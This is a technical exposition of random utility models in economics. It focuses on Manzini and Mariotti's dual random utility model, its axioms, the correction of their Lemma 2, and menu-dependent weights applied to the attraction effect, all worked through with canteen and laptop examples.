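The canteen can calculate the share of diners who value a at between $3 and $5 and c at between $2 and $4. It starts with 0.70, then subtracts 0.40 for those who value a at $3 or less and 0.35 for those who value c at $2 or less. This subtracts the people in both groups twice, so it adds back 0.25 and gets 20 percent. With smaller and smaller price steps, the canteen could find the whole joint distribution. If it had sold a and c only on separate days, it would have learned the distribution of each value but not how the two values are related.

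One testable consequence of the model is that a must lose at least as many diners when c's price falls by a dollar as c gains when a's price rises by a dollar. Anyone who would switch from a to c when a's price rises would also switch if c's price fell by the same amount instead. The prediction fails if people mind price rises more than they welcome price cuts. The model also excludes people for whom a dollar matters more after they have spent a lot, so it is more plausible for lunches than for cars.

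Uniqueness requires data on every combination of prices. Data from only the four combinations in the table show that 20 percent of the canteen's diners have values in that range, but not where in the range those values lie. Yang and Kopylov show how to test such a finite data set with a linear program, but several distributions will generally fit the data.

### Beliefs

People may also choose differently because they disagree about what is likely to happen. Suppose everyone prefers $100 to nothing, and each person chooses between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and a lottery that pays $100 with probability t. The people who think the probability of rain is above t choose the bet, so varying t reveals the distribution of beliefs.

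With three possibilities, such as rain, snow and dry weather, the experimenter can offer bets whose chance of paying $100 depends on the weather. A bet might pay with probability 0.8 if it rains, 0.3 if it snows and 0 if it stays dry. A person prefers this bet to the lottery if 0.8 times their probability of rain plus 0.3 times their probability of snow exceeds t. By changing the numbers, the experimenter can find the distribution of every weighted sum of the probabilities, so the Cramér–Wold theorem applies again.

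Lin reports that Jay Lu proved a general uniqueness result for such models in 2016, and in 2021 extended it to people averse to ambiguity, who consider a set of possible beliefs and judge each bet by the one least favorable to it. As Lin noted of a 2020 version, Lu also let people choose among lotteries over bets, and still assumed that they evaluated those lotteries by expected utility. Uniqueness then followed essentially from Gul and Pesendorfer's result.

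### The number of parameters and the number of options

Whether the distribution is unique does not depend simply on how many numbers a theory uses to describe each person. Weighted expected utility with four prizes uses only four numbers per person, yet the distribution is not unique. It is unique in Lu's model, where describing a person's set of beliefs can take infinitely many numbers. Lin also doubts that having just one more parameter than expected utility explains why the distribution is unique under disappointment aversion, since the proof uses only lotteries over the best two prizes and leaves most of the data unused.

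A large set of options does not guarantee identification either. There are infinitely many lotteries over three prizes, yet the distribution of betweenness preferences remains ambiguous even if the experimenter observes choices from every finite menu. When options are bare labels, adding more of them makes identification harder, because the limit found by Chambers and Turansick then excludes a larger share of all preference orders.

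In the cases where identification succeeds, some choice depends on a combination of a person's tastes, and the experimenter can vary that combination enough to separate the possible explanations. Nobody has yet found a general rule for which theories allow this. Caradonna and Turansick offer a practical test for models whose choice frequencies vary smoothly with their parameters.

### Following the same people

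Researchers can instead collect different data. Lin points out that if they can observe how the same people choose across any number of menus, the distribution of preferences is unique without restricting the preferences themselves. In the canteen example, each diner's choices from just {a, b} and {c, d} are enough.

The number of pairwise choices needed to find a person's ranking grows slowly with the number of options if each question can depend on the previous answers. Five choices are enough for four options, and 22 are enough for ten. By contrast, a complete table of separate choice frequencies for ten options covers more than a thousand menus. Lin reports that Dutta, Masatlioglu and Mu (2026) also obtain uniqueness from a new kind of data, which they call random binary choice paths.

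People may have to answer fewer questions if a theory restricts their preferences. Under weighted utility with three prizes, if a person is indifferent between the lotteries in each of two pairs, the lines through those pairs locate the point where all the person's indifference lines meet. A third comparison shows the direction in which preference increases. Lin uses this geometry to prove that joint choices from three pairs at a time determine the distribution, even if people don't agree that more money is better. Each person answers only three questions, but the researcher must vary the questions across people to cover all possible sets of three pairs.

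Joint data would also reveal the populations on the circle. Researchers could ask people to choose between lotteries p and q, and then between the same two lotteries after mixing each equally with a third lottery r. Expected-utility maximizers always give matching answers, but some people with weighted utility don't.

All this assumes that a person's preferences stay the same across menus. Suppose instead that each diner's preferences are drawn independently each day, with a 60 percent chance of abcd and a 40 percent chance of badc. Then 36 percent of diners will take a on the hot-food day and c on the salad day. A manager who assumed stable tastes would conclude that 36 percent of diners have the order abcd and that four types exist. Offering {a, b} on two days would reveal the mistake, because diners with stable tastes would choose the same dish both times.

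The coin toss avoids this weakness because a diner who plans for both outcomes makes one choice in one mood. So 60 percent would choose a and c, and 40 percent would choose b and d. If the diners follow expected utility theory, their plans show that there are only two moods, which no record of their separate daily choices could show.

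## Choosing with two preferences in fixed proportions

Manzini and Mariotti define a dual random utility model by two preference orders, r₁ and r₂, and a number α. The first order applies with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α, whatever is on the menu. A diner who follows the order abcd on 60 percent of days and badc on the rest fits this model with α = 0.6. "Dual" refers to the two orders, and the model is unrelated to Menahem Yaari's 1987 dual theory of choice under risk.

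The two orders may belong to one person's hot and cool states, as in earlier examples, or to two kinds of people. Manzini and Mariotti mention strategic and non-strategic players, people of high and low cognitive ability, and people who decide instinctively and those who decide after some thought. Someone may also be torn between choosing selfishly and following norms, as in experiments where one person decides how to divide money with another. For a household, the model amounts to a random dictatorship, in which one partner makes each purchase alone and the data do not show which one.

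Few populations contain exactly two preference orders. Manzini and Mariotti call the model an idealisation of cases where tastes cluster around two poles, and note that researchers have found two-peaked distributions of behaviour in quite different settings.

From here on, we assume α is not one half. If the two orders have equal weights, we cannot tell from a choice probability which order produced the choice, and most of the arguments below fail.

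### What happens when menus merge

Each order has one best option in each menu. People choose x with probability 1 if it is best under both orders, α if it is best only under r₁, 1 − α if it is best only under r₂, and 0 otherwise. Because α and 1 − α differ, we can infer from the probability which order x is best under. If α is 0.6 and people choose x with probability 0.4, then x is best under r₂ and not under r₁.

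Suppose people choose x with probability 0.6 from menu A and also from menu B. Then r₁ ranks x above everything else in A and everything else in B, so x is still its best option when we merge the two menus. Meanwhile r₂ prefers something in A to x, and that option is still available. So the probability of choosing x from the merged menu is again 0.6. The same reasoning works for the other three values. Manzini and Mariotti call this property Constant Expansion:

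if p(x, A) = p(x, B), then p(x, A ∪ B) has the same value.

Now suppose the probability is 0.6 from A but 0.4 from B. In A, x is best only under r₁, and in B only under r₂. Each order therefore prefers something in the merged menu to x, and nobody chooses x from it. This is Negative Expansion:

if p(x, A) and p(x, B) differ and both are below 1, then p(x, A ∪ B) = 0.

Both shares must be below 1 because some people may still choose an option from the merged menu when everybody chooses it from A. For example, if everybody chooses x from A and 60 percent choose it from B, then 60 percent choose it from the merged menu.

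Manzini and Mariotti use these properties to predict the effect of a new product. Suppose a phone has 60 percent of the market against its existing rival. If a survey finds that it would also get 60 percent against a planned new phone alone, the launch will not affect its sales. If the survey finds 40 percent instead, nobody will buy it once all three phones are on sale, because it is everybody's second choice. One group ranks the new phone above it and the old rival below it, and the other group does the opposite.

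Most random utility models don't behave like this. In the three-option table at the start, people chose a with probability 0.55 from {a, b} and 0.60 from {a, c}. If there were only two preference orders, these probabilities would imply that nobody chooses a from the full menu, but 40 percent did.

Together with Regularity, Constant Expansion and Negative Expansion imply that people choose at most two options from any menu, although neither property is stated in terms of the number of preference orders. Suppose people chose x, y and z from a menu of three with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we remove z, Regularity does not let the probability of x or y fall, and at least one must rise. Suppose x's rises, so that its probability against y alone is above 0.5. If its probability against z alone is the same, Constant Expansion requires x to have that probability in the full menu too, but there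 it is only 0.5. If its probability against z is different, Negative Expansion requires that nobody choose x from the full menu. (Neither of these probabilities can be 1, because then Regularity would require that nobody choose the other option from the full menu.) Both cases contradict the probabilities we assumed, and the same argument applies if y's probability rises instead. Manzini and Mariotti prove the result for menus of any size.

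Manzini and Mariotti point out that a table can satisfy Regularity and contain no probabilities other than 0, α, 1 − α and 1 without coming from two preferences in fixed proportions. For example, suppose a third of the population has each of the orders abc, bca and cab. Then two thirds choose a over b, two thirds choose b over c, two thirds choose c over a, and each option gets one third from the full menu. Every probability is 1/3 or 2/3, and even Constant Expansion holds. But a gets 2/3 against b, 1/3 against c and 1/3 from the full menu, which violates Negative Expansion.

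### Recovering both orders

If the model is correct, choices from pairs reveal both preference orders. We take α from any pair in which people do not all choose the same option. Then

- r₁ ranks x above y when p(x, {x, y}) is α or 1;
- r₂ ranks x above y when p(x, {x, y}) is 1 − α or 1.

In the canteen, the rule gives the following results.

| Pair | Choice probabilities | r₁ (weight 0.6) | r₂ (weight 0.4) |
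|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a 0.6, b 0.4 | a above b | b above a |
| {c, d} | c 0.6, d 0.4 | c above d | d above c |
| One hot dish, one salad | hot dish 1 | hot dish above salad | hot dish above salad |

The orders are abcd and badc. If instead 60 percent had chosen d over c, the orders would have been abdc and bacd. No other model with at most two preference orders fits the data, except that we can swap the labels r₁ and r₂ and replace α with 1 − α. We can't tell from the method what the orders represent. For example, a researcher who thinks a person has a hot and a cool state learns both preference orders and how often each applies, but not which order belongs to the hot state.

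If α is above one half, a majority prefers x to y exactly when r₁ ranks x above y. Majority votes between pairs therefore follow r₁ and cannot form a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti state this as weak stochastic transitivity: if at least half choose x over y and at least half choose y over z, then at least half choose x over z. Random utility models with more than two orders can violate it, as the population with orders abc, bca and cab does.

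*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) ranks stochastic choice functions by how rational they are, and finds that some dual models with fixed weights are strictly less rational than some other stochastic choice function. Whether a dual model is one of these depends on how its two utility functions compare over sets of three options. The paper notes that this result goes against the conventional view that every random utility model is rational. The result seems more troubling when the model describes one person with two moods than when it describes a population, since two groups that disagree may each be consistent.

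### Explanations with more than two orders

Random utility models with more than two orders may fit the same data as a dual model. In the canteen, every explanation except the one with two camps uses three or four orders. By Turansick's test, a dual model has such alternatives exactly when, for some k, its two orders have the same top k options but rank them differently, and also rank the remaining options differently. For example, abcd and badc both have a and b as their top two options, but they rank a and b differently, and also c and d.

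With four options, only one of the 23 orders other than abcd causes this problem, namely badc. With five options, 9 of the other 119 orders do. These counts may understate how often the problem arises, because real tastes are not random orders. People often agree about broad categories, such as hot dishes over salads, and disagree within each category, which is the pattern that creates the ambiguity.

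With more categories, the choice data restrict the distribution of preferences less. Suppose the canteen adds two desserts, e and f, which everybody ranks below the salads, and 60 percent choose e over f. The only explanation with two orders gives abcdef a weight of 0.6 and badcfe a weight of 0.4. But among all random utility models, the share of people with the order abcdef can be anything from 0 to 60 percent. With only the hot dishes and salads, at least 20 percent of diners had to agree with the majority about both pairs, whereas now every diner could disagree with the majority about at least one of the three.

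The two-camp explanation uses fewer preference orders, but its one real advantage is that the data could have contradicted it. Two camps of fixed size must split in the same proportions over the salads as over the hot dishes. If tastes in the two categories were unrelated, there would be no reason for both splits to be 60 to 40, and a matching split over the desserts would be an even greater coincidence. A good fit across many categories is therefore some evidence for two camps, but it is not conclusive, because something else might cause the equal splits. For instance, diners with no strong tastes might take whichever dish is listed first 60 percent of the time, independently in each category. A researcher could tell these cases apart by following individual diners.

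Even when only one random utility model fits, its two orders may not be anybody's preferences. The irrational diners in the chicken and steak example could imitate a dual model only because the model's two groups were exactly equal. When the two orders are less alike, an irrational population can imitate a wider range of splits. If the orders are opposites, abc and cba, Caliari and Petri's condition for three options allows a population in which nobody has a preference order whenever each order has between one third and two thirds of the weight, as in a 60–40 split.

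Caliari and Petri also use their condition on dual models to characterize the general case. They prove that a population in which everyone is irrational can produce the choice frequencies of a random utility model exactly when those frequencies are an average of dual models that each satisfy the condition.

### Two orders always fit on a line

Any dual model is also a single-crossing random utility model if we choose the given order of the options to suit it. We take r₁ as the given order and line up the population with the r₁ group first and the r₂ group second. The r₁ group ranks every pair of options as the given order does. The r₂ group reverses some pairs, and none switches back later in the line. Single crossing requires only this, so the procedure of Apesteguia and colleagues returns the same two orders.

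Single crossing allows many types, but the analyst must order the options in advance, and in the canteen the result depended on which order the manager chose. A dual model doesn't need this order, because the analyst can tell from the unequal weights which preferences go together, but it allows only two types.

A dual model can also fail single crossing under the order the analyst has in mind. Take the safe lottery s, the middling lottery m and the risky lottery r from the earlier example, and suppose 60 percent of people have the order srm and 40 percent have mrs. The two groups do not differ simply in caution, because the first likes the safest lottery best and the riskiest second. When all three lotteries are available, nobody chooses r. If we remove s, the 60 percent who chose it move to r rather than m, which violates Centrality under the order s, m, r.

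### A gap in the axioms

Manzini and Mariotti's 2016 working paper incorrectly states, as Theorem 1, that Regularity, Constant Expansion and Negative Expansion are enough to characterise the dual model with unequal weights. The proof relies on Lemma 2, the false claim that under these three properties a single α accounts for every probability in the table.

To see why, suppose that in the canteen a is now chosen over b with probability 0.7, while c is still chosen over d with probability 0.6.

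| Menus | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|
| Both hot dishes, with or without salads | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| One hot dish, with one or both salads | the hot dish 1 |
| {c, d} | c 0.6, d 0.4 |

This table satisfies Regularity, because a random utility model produces it. It also satisfies Constant Expansion. The probability of choosing a is 0.7 from every menu that contains b and 1 from every menu that does not, so if a has the same probability in two menus, it has that probability in the merged menu too. The same is true of b, with 0.3 in place of 0.7. The salads have positive probability only in the menus without a hot dish, which are {c}, {d} and {c, d}.

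Negative Expansion also holds. It applies only when an option has two different probabilities below 1 across the menus that contain it. The only probability below 1 is 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b, so the property does not apply to either. For c, the probabilities below 1 are 0.6 and 0. Any menu that contains c but from which nobody chooses it also contains a hot dish. Merging that menu with {c, d} keeps the hot dish, so nobody chooses c from the merged menu, as the property requires. The same argument applies to d.

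But two preference orders cannot produce this table, because they would have to split the population in the same proportions over both pairs, and the splits here are 70–30 and 60–40. Since 70 percent of diners prefer a to b and 40 percent prefer d to c, at least 10 percent must do both. One explanation gives the order abcd a weight of 0.6, abdc 0.1 and badc 0.3. There are many others, as in the original canteen.

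The proof of Lemma 2 does not cover this case. It assumes, for contradiction, that two menus split in different proportions, and then merges them. At most two options can have positive probability in the merged menu. If one comes from each original menu, their probabilities do not add up to 1, which is a contradiction. But both may come from the same menu, as a and b do here, and then there is no contradiction.

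This is also the only kind of exception. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.7 and beats c with probability 0.6. Negative Expansion then implies that nobody chooses a from {a, b, c}. Regularity limits b to at most 0.3 and c to at most 0.4, so the three probabilities can't add up to 1. A similar argument works for other numbers, so uncertain pairs that share an option must split in the same proportions. Two uncertain pairs can therefore split differently only if every choice between an option in one and an option in the other is certain. Regularity then requires both options in one pair to always beat both options in the other. The three axioms allow a separate pair of camps, with its own proportions, in each category of options.

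Manzini, Mariotti and Petri (2019), in *Corrigendum to “Dual random utility maximisation”*, acknowledge that Lemma 2 of Manzini and Mariotti's 2018 article, and therefore its Theorem 1, is incorrect as stated. They correct this by adding an axiom. The 2018 article uses "dual random utility maximisation" for the model in which the weights may change with the menu, and treats fixed weights as a special case. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* follows this usage and calls the fixed-weight model "uniform". The working paper uses "dual random utility maximisation" for fixed weights only. Its Theorem 2, which also covers equal weights, depends on the same lemma, and the 0.7 and 0.6 example is a counterexample to that theorem too.

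Regularity and Negative Expansion are enough if all uncertain pairs split in the same proportions, α and 1 − α. Constant Expansion then follows. We first build r₁ and r₂ from the pairs, as above, and then check two things.

First, neither order can contain a cycle. Suppose r₁ ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, and the choice from each pair were uncertain. Each option would be chosen with probability α in one pair and 1 − α in the other. By Negative Expansion, all three would have probability zero in {x, y, z}, which is impossible. If some of the three choices are certain, Regularity rules out the cycle.

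Second, the two orders must give the right probabilities for larger menus. Let x be the best option in a menu under r₁ and y the best under r₂, and let z be any other option in the menu. In pairwise choices, z is chosen over x with probability 0 or 1 − α, and over y with probability 0 or α. If either probability is 0, then z also has probability 0 in the larger menu, by Regularity. If neither is 0, the two probabilities differ, so z has probability 0 in {x, y, z} by Negative Expansion, and therefore in the larger menu by Regularity. So people choose only x and y. By Regularity, x has probability at most α and y at most 1 − α, and since these probabilities sum to 1, they must equal α and 1 − α. If x and y are the same option, it is chosen over each other option with probability 1, so everybody chooses it from the menu.

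One objection to using this condition as an axiom is that it comes close to restating the model, as Manzini and Mariotti say of a similar condition. Constant and Negative Expansion describe behaviour without referring to two states. The objection hardly matters to someone with data to test, because the condition is easy to check and without it a researcher could mistake three or four types of people for two.

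### When the data cover only pairs

For general random utility models, nobody has found a manageable way to tell whether choices from pairs come from some distribution over preference orders. *A game theoretic approach to the binary stochastic choice problem* gives an implicit equivalent condition. Its main use is to derive explicit necessary conditions on the choice probabilities, including a set that generalises earlier ones by Cohen and Falmagne and by Fishburn.

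Manzini, Mariotti and Petri (2025), in *The stochastic 2-binary choice problem*, solve the problem for models with at most two preference orders. They point out that this case differs in structure from the general one. In the general case, the tables that fit a random utility model form a solid with flat faces, which linear inequalities can describe, and pooling two populations always gives another table in the solid. But pooling two populations that each have at most two orders can produce a population with three or more.

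For example, suppose we pool the canteen's diners with an equal number of people who all have the order abdc. Each group on its own fits a dual model. The pooled group splits 80–20 between a and b, and 30–70 between c and d. Two preference orders in fixed proportions cannot produce both splits. The tables that fit a dual model therefore do not form a solid of that kind, and no list of linear inequalities can describe them exactly.

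With unequal weights, a researcher can still check a table of pairs by hand:

1. Check that all the uncertain pairs split in the same proportions.
2. Construct r₁ and r₂ by the rule given earlier.
3. Check that neither contains a cycle.

A table that passes every step comes from the two orders just constructed, and a table that fails any step does not come from a dual model. Suppose that 60 percent choose a over b, 60 percent choose b over c, and 40 percent choose a over c. The proportions match, but r₁ would have to rank a above b, b above c and c above a, so the table fails. Equal weights are the hard case, because every uncertain pair splits evenly and the researcher has to work out which preference belongs to which order.

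If 60 percent choose a over c instead, the table passes, and the orders are abc with weight 0.6 and cba with weight 0.4. When all three options are available, the dual model predicts that nobody chooses b, because b is in the middle of both orders. If we allow any distribution over preference orders, b's share could be anything from 0 to 40 percent. It is 40 percent if, for instance, abc, acb, bac, bca and cab each have a weight of 0.2.

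Limiting the number of orders thus makes data on pairs much more informative, because the data then yield a single prediction instead of a wide range. The researcher can test that prediction by offering one more menu. Limiting the orders to a line, as single-crossing models do, also makes data on pairs more informative. *Binary single-crossing random utility models* (2023) studies these models with such data.

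### Testing the model

Manzini and Mariotti's working paper does not test the model on data, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tested the version with fixed weights. Their evidence of two-peaked behaviour supports the model only indirectly, because a distribution with two peaks can contain more than two preference orders.

A test would have to deal with sampling error, because the axioms depend on whether two probabilities are exactly equal. Manzini and Mariotti note that tests of Luce's rule face the same difficulty. It is serious here because the model's predictions change abruptly. If an option's true probability is 0.6 from each of two menus, its probability from the merged menu is also 0.6, but if it is 0.6 from one and 0.4 from the other, its probability from the merged menu is zero. It is fairly easy to tell 0.6 from 0.4, but telling 0.6 from 0.7, as in the example that refutes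 Lemma 2, takes roughly 350 observations from each menu at the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

The model also implies that, between them, people choose at most two of the options on any menu. In a large sample, somebody will probably choose a third by mistake or because of an unusual taste, and one such choice is enough to reject the model if we read it literally. Manzini and Mariotti suggest adding random errors to the utilities in each of the two states and letting those utilities depend on variables the researcher can observe. They leave open which specification would suit such data best, and whether equally simple conditions exist for models with three or more preference orders.

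## Equal weights, and weights that change with the menu

If two preference orders each apply half the time, every share strictly between 0 and 1 is one half, so the size of a share no longer shows which order picked the option. Manzini and Mariotti study this special case closely because it is essential for analysing a more flexible model, in which the weights change from menu to menu.

### Losing the labels

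Suppose half the people have the order acb and half have bca.

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| {a, c} | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| {b, c} | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {a, b, c} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Half choose c from {a, c} and the other half choose c from {b, c}. In the merged menu, each half prefers another option to c, so nobody chooses c. This violates Constant Expansion, which says that an option with the same share in two menus keeps that share when we merge the menus. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, c's share would be 0.4 in one menu and 0.6 in the other, and Negative Expansion would correctly predict a share of zero in the merged menu.

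Choices from pairs are therefore no longer enough to find the two orders. The orders abc and cba also split every pair evenly, but with them, nobody chooses b from the full menu. So if a survey finds that a phone would get half the market against its existing rival and half against a planned new phone, launching the new phone might leave the first phone's sales unchanged or reduce them to zero.

Majority choices can also become inconsistent. With equal weights on the orders cab and bca, half the people choose a over b and half choose b over c, but everyone chooses c over a. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, which every dual model with unequal weights satisfies.

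Nearly equal weights cause the same problem in practice as exactly equal weights, which may be rare. If α is 0.52, a researcher has to tell 0.52 from 0.48 to know which order produced a choice. At the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, that takes about 2,450 observations from each menu.

With exactly equal weights, the data also give no evidence that anybody holds either order. As in the chicken and steak example, two groups of equal size can make mistakes that cancel out. The condition that Caliari and Petri proved implies that a population with no rational members can always produce the same choice data as two equally weighted orders, unless those orders differ only in their last two places.

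### How many pairs of orders fit

In the canteen with even splits, two dual models produce the same table. One pairs the ranking abcd with badc, and the other pairs abdc with bacd. These are Fishburn's two populations, the two ends of the range of explanations.

To count the possibilities in general, we divide the options into the smallest possible blocks such that both orders rank everything in an earlier block above everything in a later one. The canteen's blocks are {a, b} and {c, d}. A block with one option causes no ambiguity, so we count only the blocks with two or more options and call their number k.

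In each order, the highest-ranked option on a menu comes from the earliest block represented there. Choices from a menu therefore depend only on the rankings within that block, and the data are the same however we pair the rankings of one block with those of the next. For each of the k blocks, we can assign either of its two rankings to r₁ and the other to r₂, which gives 2^k assignments. Reversing every assignment just swaps the names r₁ and r₂, so 2^(k−1) different pairs of orders fit the data.

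If the canteen adds two desserts, e and f, that everybody ranks below the others, and people are also evenly split between the two, then k is 3 and there are four possibilities.

| Order of those who prefer a to b | Order of those who prefer b to a |
|---|---|
| abcdef | badcfe |
| abcdfe | badcef |
| abdcef | bacdfe |
| abdcfe | bacdef |

With ten such categories, there would be 512.

Manzini and Mariotti state that these swaps are the only source of ambiguity. To see why, suppose the two orders disagree about a and b, and also about b and c, so that all three options are in the same block. If half the people choose b from {a, b, c}, one order ranks b above both of the others. If nobody does, one order ranks b above a and the other ranks b above c. Either way, once we fix which order ranks b above a, we also know which ranks b above c. All the disagreements in a block are linked through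 shared options in this way, so settling one settles the rest. Different blocks have no such link, because the orders never disagree about options in different blocks.

### Conditions for equal weights

Since Constant Expansion fails, Manzini and Mariotti replace it with Contraction Consistency. They say that b *impacts* a in a menu if adding b lowers the probability of choosing a. Contraction Consistency requires that if b impacts a in some menu, b also impacts a in every subset of that menu that contains a.

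Every random utility model satisfies this condition. If adding b lowers a's share, some order with positive weight ranks a first in the original menu and ranks b above a. That order still ranks a first when we remove other options, so adding b to the smaller menu also lowers a's share.

Regularity alone doesn't guarantee Contraction Consistency. Suppose choices from every pair of the options a, b, c and d split evenly. Options a and c get half each from {a, b, c}, a and d get half each from {a, b, d}, and c and d get half each whenever both are on the menu. Adding d to {a, b, c} then lowers a's share from one half to zero, but adding d to {a, b} leaves it at one half.

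Two orders that disagree about every pair must be exact opposites, so of any three options, nobody chooses the one ranked in the middle. Here b would have to rank between a and c, between a and d, and between c and d. This is impossible because each of a, c and d ranks either above or below b, so at least two of them must be on the same side of it.

If every probability in a table is 0, 1/2 or 1, the table comes from at most two orders with equal weights exactly when it satisfies Regularity and Contraction Consistency. This part of Manzini and Mariotti's Theorem 2 does not depend on the lemma that Manzini and colleagues later corrected. The theorem also lists Negative Expansion, but Regularity already implies it here. If an option has different probabilities below 1 in two menus, one of them must be 0, so by Regularity the option also has probability 0 in the merged menu.

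The proof builds the orders from the top down. We put an option that people choose from the full menu first in r₁, then remove it and see whose share rises. In the evenly split canteen, removing a raises only b's share, so b comes second. Removing b as well raises the shares of both c and d. We can put either next in r₁, as long as we put the other one next in r₂. This free choice is the ambiguity between the two pairs of orders. (If the shares of two options rise, but only one of them loses customers to each of the removed options, that one comes next.)

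With equal weights, the numbers in the table contain no more information than a list of the options that people sometimes choose from each menu. Manzini and Mariotti compare this case with "top-and-the-top", a deterministic rule that Kfir Eliaz, Michael Richter and Ariel Rubinstein studied in 2011. A person following it has two orders and selects every option that is best under at least one of them, as a committee might pick two finalists for a job.

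Part of Constant Expansion still holds under that rule. Suppose x is a finalist in menu A, in menu B and in their overlap, and the overlap has a second finalist, y. Then only one of the two orders ranks x above y. Since y is available in both A and B, that order must have selected x in both, so x is also a finalist in the merged menu. Here we infer from the overlap that the same order selected x in both menus, whereas before we inferred it from the unequal weights.

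### Letting the weights change

Fixed weights are natural if α is the share of a population that holds one of the orders, but less so for one person with two moods. Manzini and Mariotti suggest that the short-term self may be more likely to take control when the menu includes tempting dishes, and that time pressure may matter more when the menu is long. In a household, one partner may usually decide about some goods and the other about others.

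In the menu-dependent dual model, the two orders are the same in every menu, but α can differ from menu to menu, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1. Manzini and Mariotti call this model "dual" in their 2018 article.

The model places no restriction on the size of any share between 0 and 1. It restricts only whether choosing an option is impossible, possible or certain, which Manzini and Mariotti call the mode of choice. They say that b *modally impacts* a if adding b makes a possible choice of a impossible, or makes a certain choice of a uncertain. Their three axioms are:

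- **Modal Regularity:** when a menu shrinks, an option that people sometimes chose is still sometimes chosen if it remains available, and one that they always chose is still always chosen.
- **Modal Impact Consistency:** if people sometimes choose b after we add it to a menu, b modally impacts at least one option that was already there.
- **Modal Contraction Consistency:** if b modally impacts a in a menu, it also does so in every smaller menu that contains a.

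To see why Modal Impact Consistency holds in the model, suppose people sometimes choose b after we add it. Then at least one order ranks b first. Before we added b, that order ranked some other option, a, first. If both orders ranked a first, a was certain to be chosen and no longer is. If only one did, a was a possible choice and is now impossible.

The first two axioms together imply that people ever choose at most two options from any menu. Suppose they sometimes chose each of x, y and z from the same menu. By Modal Regularity, they would also sometimes choose each of the three from {x, y, z}, and each of x and y from {x, y}. Neither x nor y would then be certain to be chosen from {x, y}, and adding z would make neither impossible. So z would have no modal impact even though people sometimes choose it, which contradicts the second axiom.

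Manzini and Mariotti prove that a table fits the model exactly when it satisfies all three axioms. Their proof replaces every probability strictly between 0 and 1 with one half. If the original table came from two orders with changing weights, the new table comes from the same two orders with equal weights. Conversely, if two equally weighted orders produce the new table, we can recover the original by setting α in each menu to the original share of the option that r₁ ranks first. The modal axioms give the new table the properties required for equal weights. The error in the lemma does not affect this result, because the new table contains only 0, 1/2 and 1.

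The proof also shows that if the weights can change, the ambiguity of the equal-weight case applies to every table. In the original canteen, where both pairs split 60–40, fixed weights led to the orders abcd and badc. With changing weights, the orders abdc and bacd also fit, if α is 0.6 whenever both hot dishes are on the menu and 0.4 when the menu is {c, d}. An analyst who does not know how the blocks go together cannot tell whether α changed. When both orders select the same option, as they do from {a, c}, the choices give no information about α.

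Changing weights can also explain the table that refuted the lemma, in which a is chosen over b with probability 0.7 and c over d with probability 0.6. The orders abcd and badc fit this table if α is 0.7 for the hot dishes and 0.6 for the salads. But a random utility model with three orders and fixed weights also fits it, so unequal splits are not evidence that α changes between menus.

When the weights change with the menu, majority choices can even form a cycle. Suppose people choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time. From all three options, they choose a two thirds of the time and b the rest. The orders acb and bca produce these frequencies if α, the weight on acb, is 2/3 for {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and 1/3 for {a, c} and {b, c}.

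### The attraction effect

The main reason to let α change is that people sometimes violate Regularity. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues discuss the attraction (or asymmetric dominance), compromise and similarity effects, which have been studied in psychology, economics and marketing.

Suppose a shop sells two laptops. The target, t, costs $500 and runs for 12 hours on a charge. The other, o, costs $350 and runs for 8 hours. The shop then adds a decoy, d, which costs $550 and runs for 11 hours. The decoy is worse than t in both price and battery life, but worse than o only in price. In the attraction effect, adding such a decoy makes people more likely to choose t.

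In the menu-dependent model, a shopper ranks the laptops tod with probability α and otd otherwise. Suppose the decoy draws attention to battery life and raises α from 0.50 to 0.65.

| Menu | α | t | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {t, o} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| {t, o, d} | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| {t, d} | any | 1 | – | 0 |
| {o, d} | any | – | 1 | 0 |

Adding the decoy d raises the share of t by 15 percentage points. This violates Regularity, so no random utility model can produce the table. But the table satisfies all three modal axioms, because d changes only the sizes of two shares that were already between 0 and 1.

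If the same population faces both menus, at least 15 percent of people must switch from o to t when d is added. Nobody with a single preference order would do this. The model therefore explains the effect by letting each person's preferences change between menus, rather than by mixing people with different stable preferences.

Pooling people who each satisfy Regularity cannot produce a violation either, even if their choices are random, because if no one's probability of choosing an option rises when the menu grows, the average cannot rise. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example that pools two people who choose with some randomness and who each violate Regularity. Adding z raises the probability of choosing x from 0.2 to 0.3 for one person and from 0.7 to 0.8 for the other, so the average rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Pooling does create a reversal in this example, since y beats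 x on average in the pair but x gets a majority from the menu of three.

### Compromise and similarity

In the compromise effect, the added option is extreme. For example, the shop might add a laptop that costs $650 and runs for 16 hours, so that t becomes the middle choice. Manzini and Mariotti use the same two orders and again suppose that adding the option raises α. They don't assume that people seek compromises. They cite an experiment by Daniel Mochon and Shane Frederick, which suggests that the order of presentation may explain the effect better, because the option listed second seems more salient whatever its attributes.

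The similarity effect fits the model less well. It usually means that a new option takes customers mainly from the existing option it most resembles. Suppose t and o each have half the market, and a near copy of o arrives and takes half of o's customers. The shares become 0.50 for t and 0.25 each for o and its copy. The menu-dependent dual model fails because people now choose three options, and two preferences can select at most two. Manzini and Mariotti list similarity among the effects that violate Regularity, but Regularity holds here, and a random utility model with fixed weights on three orders explains the data. The dual model covers only cases in which the newcomer shifts demand between t and o without attracting any buyers.

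They also apply the model to "phantom" decoys, which are better than the target but unavailable. The usual orders tod and otd make little sense here, because they rank the phantom last. If we leave the phantom off the menu because nobody can choose it, shoppers face the same menu, {t, o}, whether or not the phantom is present. The weight α would then have to depend on something other than the menu.

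### Limits of the model

The model's strongest prediction is that nobody chooses the decoy when t and o are both available. As with fixed weights, one such choice refutes the model if we read it literally. A compromise decoy is especially likely to be chosen, since some people may want the laptop with the longest battery life.

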